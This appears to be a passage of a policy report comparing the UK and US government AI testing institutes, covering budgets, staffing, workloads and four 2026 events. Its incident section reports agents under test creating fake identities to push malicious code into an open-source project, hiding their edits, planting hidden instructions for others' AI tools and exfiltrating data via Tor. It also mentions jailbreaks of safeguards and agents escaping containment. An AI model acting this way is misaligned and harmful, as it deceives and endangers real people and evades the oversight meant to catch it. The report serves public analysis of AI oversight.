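The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff. It put its total workforce at about 200 in a June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*. It has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

The American center receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which describes it as tiny. If each employee cost $200,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. The center can also borrow experts from other agencies, so its effort is somewhat larger than its budget suggests. Even so, the United States hosts most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

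OpenAI used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for one part of its automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. Renting that much computing power at, say, $1.50 an hour would cost $300,000, or 3% of the American center's annual budget. The estimate leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. Leading developers can easily afford such tests because they spend billions of dollars a year on computing.

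However, the cost of running a test varies widely. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on Zero Energy cost roughly $2,000, based on the median price of a run. The main expense was the skilled work of building the network. Other tests need huge numbers of tokens, and the British institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The American center can probably afford to repeat a British hacking test, but it would have more trouble designing a new one.

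Skilled people are scarce as well as expensive. In June 2026 UK AISI offered its next director £100,000 to £162,500. *Chief Research Officer*, its advert for the director's scientific co-leader, offered £230,000 to £240,000. These are high salaries for British civil servants, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute still pays less than the private sector.

Speed matters in hiring too. AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British law normally requires open competition for civil service jobs, which takes longer. Since 2024 the commission has let the institute fill certain specialist roles without open competition, under "class approvals" that cover a type of job instead of one person. In return, the institute must give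 candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it hires.

Such appointments have fixed terms. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a 24-month term, notified in April 2025, for the institute's head of testing. Unless the institute extends it, the job will fall vacant around spring 2027. Fixed terms make it easier to recruit people from industry temporarily, but the institute may lose them just as they have learned how its tests go wrong.

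### Changes at the top

The American center has had more trouble keeping a leader. ABC News reports that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days. Chris Fall took over but resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason.

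The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that around April Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the president's science adviser and the national cyber director to help manage the center.

Testing continued through at least part of the turnover, and the center and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 only days after news of Fall's resignation. Turnover is more likely to harm work that needs a leader with authority, such as negotiating for longer access or asking Congress for money. Britain has had vacancies too. UK AISI was recruiting for both of its top posts in June, but it advertised them openly and expected the new director to stay at least three years.

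### How many models would be under review at once

A simple formula from the study of queues, known as Little's law, gives a rough idea of the workload:

models under review = new models per day × days per review

Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. If each had received a full 30-day review, an average of about 2.4 models would have been under review at once (4 ÷ 49 × 30). With five companies releasing models at that pace, the average would be about 12. UK AISI could then assign about eight of its technical staff to each model, if they did no other work.

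Twelve is probably too high an estimate for the companies' normal pace. OpenAI also released four models that autumn, but over nearly 11 weeks. Some releases are also closely related. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, so testers would not need to examine its abilities twice. Reviews can also be shorter than 30 days, which is the maximum in the American order. If every review took four days, like the hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the five companies would have fewer than two models under review on average. Short reviews are one way a small institute can keep up, but they leave work unfinished, as with GPT-6 Astra.

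Other assumptions make the estimate too low. More than five companies build models worth testing, especially if you include Chinese developers. The formula counts each model once, although AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview about a month apart. If every release needed a second review of 15 days, the average would rise from 12 to 18. The formula also leaves out the time testers need to build new tests.

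The number of models under review also varies around its average. If launches came at random, an institute with an average of 12 models under review would have 16 or more about one day in six. Real launches are probably more bunched, since companies like to answer a rival's new model with one of their own. An institute staffed only for the average would therefore have to shorten its tests when the most new models were arriving.

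### Models in use before launch

A company's staff may use a model for weeks before the company releases it. During that time, an employee could misuse the model, a thief could copy it, or the model could do harm while working on the company's systems. Faster tests before launch would not remove these risks if staff were already using the model when the tests began.

OpenAI's engineers used GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent before its release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an evaluation required before internal use. Staff first worked with the model under restrictions, and a monitoring system could alert people able to stop the model. OpenAI also paused uses of the model that didn't yet meet the new rules. In effect, the company ran a small licensing system in which it was both applicant and regulator.

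State testers have some access to this stage. By May 2026 the US center had evaluated unreleased advanced models. In July UK AISI described attacks its staff had carried out on leading developers' internal monitors to see whether a misbehaving model could get past them. Testing a monitor may be more efficient than testing each model, because a company can use the same monitor for many models. But testers need the company's invitation, as they do for tests before launch, and a company can start using a model internally without announcing a date that outsiders could plan around.

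### Models that change after launch

Developers also change models that people are already using. OpenAI warns that the scores for older models in its comparisons may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it published at launch. A government report on the launch version might therefore describe a model that customers can no longer get.

A product can become riskier even if the model stays the same. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a section to the system card about dots, always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works all day has more opportunities to do damage than a chatbot that only responds when asked, and people give it access to more accounts. Testers who examined GPT-6 Astra in August could have tested for these risks only if they had known about dots.

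Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that a government can test a model again. Anthropic withdrew the model and brought it back with a new classifier, a program that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that testers from the US center examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A company might later loosen such a filter to please its customers, and that change would deserve a test as much as the original launch.

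No public rule specifies which changes to a model should trigger a new test. Developers make small changes too often for a government to examine each one, but they could agree to report any change to the safeguards against using a model for weapons or hacking, and any new product that lets a model act on its own. Testers could then choose which of these to test.

### Testing fewer models

Some supporters of the institutes doubt that they should try to test every model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI has much to offer besides testing models before launch, including helping private testing firms and researching neglected security problems. They think the institute should avoid overstretching its staff, and that shifting its emphasis would free up some of their time.

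Many releases are also weaker than models that testers have already seen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model as less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models, so another full hacking test might add little. OpenAI has already applied this reasoning to its own testing, skipping its most advanced biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because the model had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones.

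If a third of new models received 30 days of review and the rest received five, the average review would last about 13 days. In the example with five companies, between five and six models would be under review at a time instead of 12.

This approach has two weaknesses. Testers would have to trust the developer's results when deciding which models to skip, and a less capable model can still be worse in other ways. Anthropic rates Sonnet 5's risk of acting against its developer's intentions as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. An institute could guard against both problems by giving every model a short check and choosing a few of the weaker ones at random for a full review.

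### Testing automatically

Automation could also let the same staff test more models. AISI has released optstop, a tool that ends a test early once the result is precise enough. Other AISI tools generate attacks on safeguards and help staff read long transcripts. These tools should save time, especially on tests that staff repeat for every model.

It isn't clear how much they have raised output. Neither institute has published figures for evaluations per employee before and after it introduced them, and the UK total of "more than 30" models is too vague to show a change. UK AISI's technical staff also more than tripled in two years, so even a clear rise in the number of tests might be due to hiring.

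Automation helps least with building test environments, the slowest part of the work. A program can run a hundred attacks on a simulated network overnight, but people still spend months building the network. AI models write much of the software at leading developers and could probably help build such networks too. Testers would then have to check that a model had not left weaknesses that it, or a closely related model, could find.

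## Single events of 2026 and what they show about the model

Four events in 2026 put the British and American model of testing without certifying under unusual strain. In June a US order took two Anthropic models offline, and in July AI agents under test at UK AISI attacked strangers on the internet. In September the White House asked developers to hold new models back from British testers, and in the second half of the year the US center stopped publishing its research. A single event can show that something is possible, but not how often it will happen. The accounts of three of these events also rely partly on journalists' anonymous sources.

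### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later everybody lost access to both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had told the company to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order therefore had the effect of a ban in the United States, though it was not formally one.

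Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in export law for the Commerce Department's action. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because they might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Commerce often sends these notices, known as "is-informed letters", privately to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but one that covered every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

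The legal argument was also new, because Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power. Anthropic complied with the letter, but a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The event proves that the US government can get a frontier model switched off within hours, whether or not the law allows it.

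How officials reached the decision is less certain, because Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) relied largely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that a US official confirmed who sent the letter. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) also covers the end of the suspension. The table shows the source for each step.

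| June 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Anthropic |
| 11 June, night | Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down | Unnamed Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter | Anthropic; a US official, in Bloomberg |
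| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| 26 June | A second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 | Mayer Brown |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models | Anthropic; Miller |

The government's own testers don't seem to have raised the alarm. Anthropic says the US government and UK AISI both spent time attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so this was another American release that governments had at least partly tested. No tester found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and that the government had not objected.

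Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, one of its major investors. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding looks narrow. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the researchers had used known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws themselves, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Eight other models, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also do the exploit task when Anthropic gave it to them.

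Anthropic had an interest in that result. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse than what the Amazon report described.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The US center tested the old and new safeguards before the relaunch. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, provide staff and computing power for government tests, and share advance copies of its threat reports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox, an email company.

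Officials "approve" things under a licensing law, and Congress has passed no such law for AI models. The order to Anthropic came ten days after Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review and ruled out using it as the basis for a permit. An administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would now have to go through the administration. On 26 June another developer announced that it would first release its next models to a small group of partners, at the government's request. One of Axios's sources called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". If companies expect an order like the one Anthropic received, they have reason to ask for approval even though the framework is voluntary.

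This was enforcement without a certification regime. Officials blocked a product and later let it return, but they had published no standard that it had failed and no procedure for getting it back on sale. Just Security expects more private, one-off orders of this kind unless the government considers broader safety rules. Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at Commerce, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Some commentators suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. Published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test.

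Anthropic, whose chief executive wants regulators to be able to block releases, objected that this order followed no transparent process set out in law. The company has started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
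- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first point, because weaker models could do the same things. A scale like this could give governments a threshold for acting, though developers have an interest in setting it high.

### When a test reached real people

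By late July UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in its own research environment. Staff were comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them across 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents acted against real people and organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models never did in 44 runs. A fifth is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

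In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It created fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent files to strangers and planted hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being careful.

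AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some of the prompts contained mistakes that made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistakes don't fully explain what happened. Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people, and AISI doesn't know how far they understood that they were dealing with real people rather than part of the test.

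On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. But the agents had already been active for about three days, because the institute had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

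Over the following days, staff checked all 122 runs using software and expert readers. They worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left and warn the users the agents had contacted. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and also released a technical report. It began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour and discussed an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

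The institute also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had changed its internet controls, monitoring and test design. On 1 October AISI reported that it had finished this first phase of work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. On 23 October AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and Anthropic carried out its own investigation.

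AISI itself publicly disclosed nearly all of this, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules. Institutions rarely publish this much about their own mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, calls the experiment reasonable practice and the disclosure right, though he thinks the institute should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said more bluntly, "You just don't test without monitoring." Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, dislikes describing the agents as "going rogue", because people had asked them to hack and given them the means to do it.

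Developers had similar failures. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and a testing error at Meta put a model online, where it exploited a flaw at another company. These cases suggest that the danger comes from testing agents that are good at hacking, whoever runs the test. The British incident shows that a competent public body can make this mistake, but a single case can't show how often such bodies do.

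AISI's most dangerous cyber tests were still suspended when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. This pause may be one reason the model's results on the Zero Energy network took 89 days to appear.

AISI investigated itself, chose its own outside reviewer and decided when to start again. It seems to have done this conscientiously, but it did not have to satisfy an independent regulator first. If an accredited laboratory had let its tests reach the public in this way, the accrediting authority could have suspended its accreditation until the laboratory fixed the fault.

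### The models held back from Britain

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request is fairly certain, since unnamed officials on both sides support the story. The White House did not reply to questions from either news organisation.

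A senior American official explained to Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. "This has been our policy with every new frontier model," the official said. This makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown software flaws is most useful to the defenders who get it first. But British testers received GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September, so either American agencies had already finished with that model or the policy had exceptions.

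Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the only model known to have been withheld from Britain's AISI. Anthropic withheld it around the start of September, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it for now and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to three more models, all released on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company has confirmed that it kept those from British testers before launch. After launch, the institute could use the public versions as any customer could, with the safeguards on.

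On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says that representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions. In November OpenAI gave UK AISI an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which is stronger evidence because it shows that at least one developer was sharing models again.

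The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 about three weeks before the first report, so AISI may have been without some models for well over a month. A longer interruption would have done more damage, but AISI still had plenty of work to do on models it already had. On 28 September, in the middle of the dispute, it published its findings on one of them, GPT-6 Astra, which had made unauthorised attacks in simulations.

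Britain had no legal remedy. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making access a condition of sale. That might have helped with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic wants to sell in Britain, but not with Mythos 5.1, which British customers couldn't buy.

The export order in June covered allied countries as well as adversaries, so on its face it barred UK AISI from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless Commerce issued a licence. The dispute shows that Britain's early access depends on Washington as well as on the companies. Washington could ask the companies to withhold models again and lose almost nothing by doing so, though one dispute can't show how often this will happen.

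### The American center's silence

The US government's testing center has told the public very little since the summer. Congress began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November. The center had released its assessment of Kimi K3 with the British in late July, so the halt seems to have begun around then. By contrast, AISI published eight items between its incident report in August and 26 October, despite its pause and the dispute over access.

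The center's relationship with the White House is harder to establish than its publication of reports, which anyone can check. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both insisted on anonymity to protect current staff. They knew of the conversations, which makes their account credible, but the AP did not report that anyone had changed or suppressed a finding.

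The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the center, and its statement did not mention the center's reporting arrangement or silence. The White House said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would keep the United States ahead in the technology for the good of its citizens.

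Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this kind of work. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, which is plausible given its small budget. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

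The Associated Press compares the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets safety standards. That agency also belongs to the executive branch, but drivers and rival engineers can look at its results. I think publishing results matters more than which office the staff report to. If the center published its tests, outsiders could compare them with British results on the same models and ask about any odd differences. While it publishes nothing, they can't tell whether a finding has been softened.

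For Fable 5, the public has only Anthropic's word that the center's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". They may well have said so, but Anthropic wanted to relaunch the model, and readers can't see what the researchers tested or what reservations they had. If the researchers did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is odd that their own department had just forced the model offline, and a published report might have explained why.

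The halt could have innocent causes, such as the lack of a permanent director or a move towards classified work. The center could state the cause without revealing secrets.

### Which problems a certifier would share

The dispute over access is the clearest case of the problem with testing without legal powers. If British law required a certificate before sale, Osprey's maker would have to bring the model to the certifier. A request from Washington to wait would then delay the company's British sales, giving it a reason to argue with the White House. A certifier still couldn't get access to a model that wasn't being sold in Britain, and if Washington refused to give way, British customers wouldn't get the model.

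Legal powers would not have made the July tests safer. A certifier also has to find out what a model can do without its filters, so it would run similar attacks and need the same precautions. It would also find it harder to pause testing. AISI could suspend its riskiest tests for about two months without delaying any launches, because developers don't need its approval. If the law required those tests before release, officials would have to choose between holding up every new model and letting some through untested, and they would be under heavy pressure to restart the tests too soon.

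Political influence would be a bigger danger for a certifier than for the US center, since a certifier's decision could be worth billions of dollars to a company. The best protections would be a legal duty to publish, a fixed term for the director and a budget that ministers or presidents can't cut on their own. Congress could give the center much of this protection without giving it the power to block a model.

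Fable 5 would have been difficult for a certifier too. Testers from two governments had attacked its safeguards before launch, yet Amazon phoned officials two days after the release. Since no developer can rule out every jailbreak, a certifier would need a rule for deciding which ones are serious enough to cancel a certificate. But it could publish that rule in advance, show the developer the evidence and hear an appeal, whereas Anthropic got a phone call and a 90-minute deadline.
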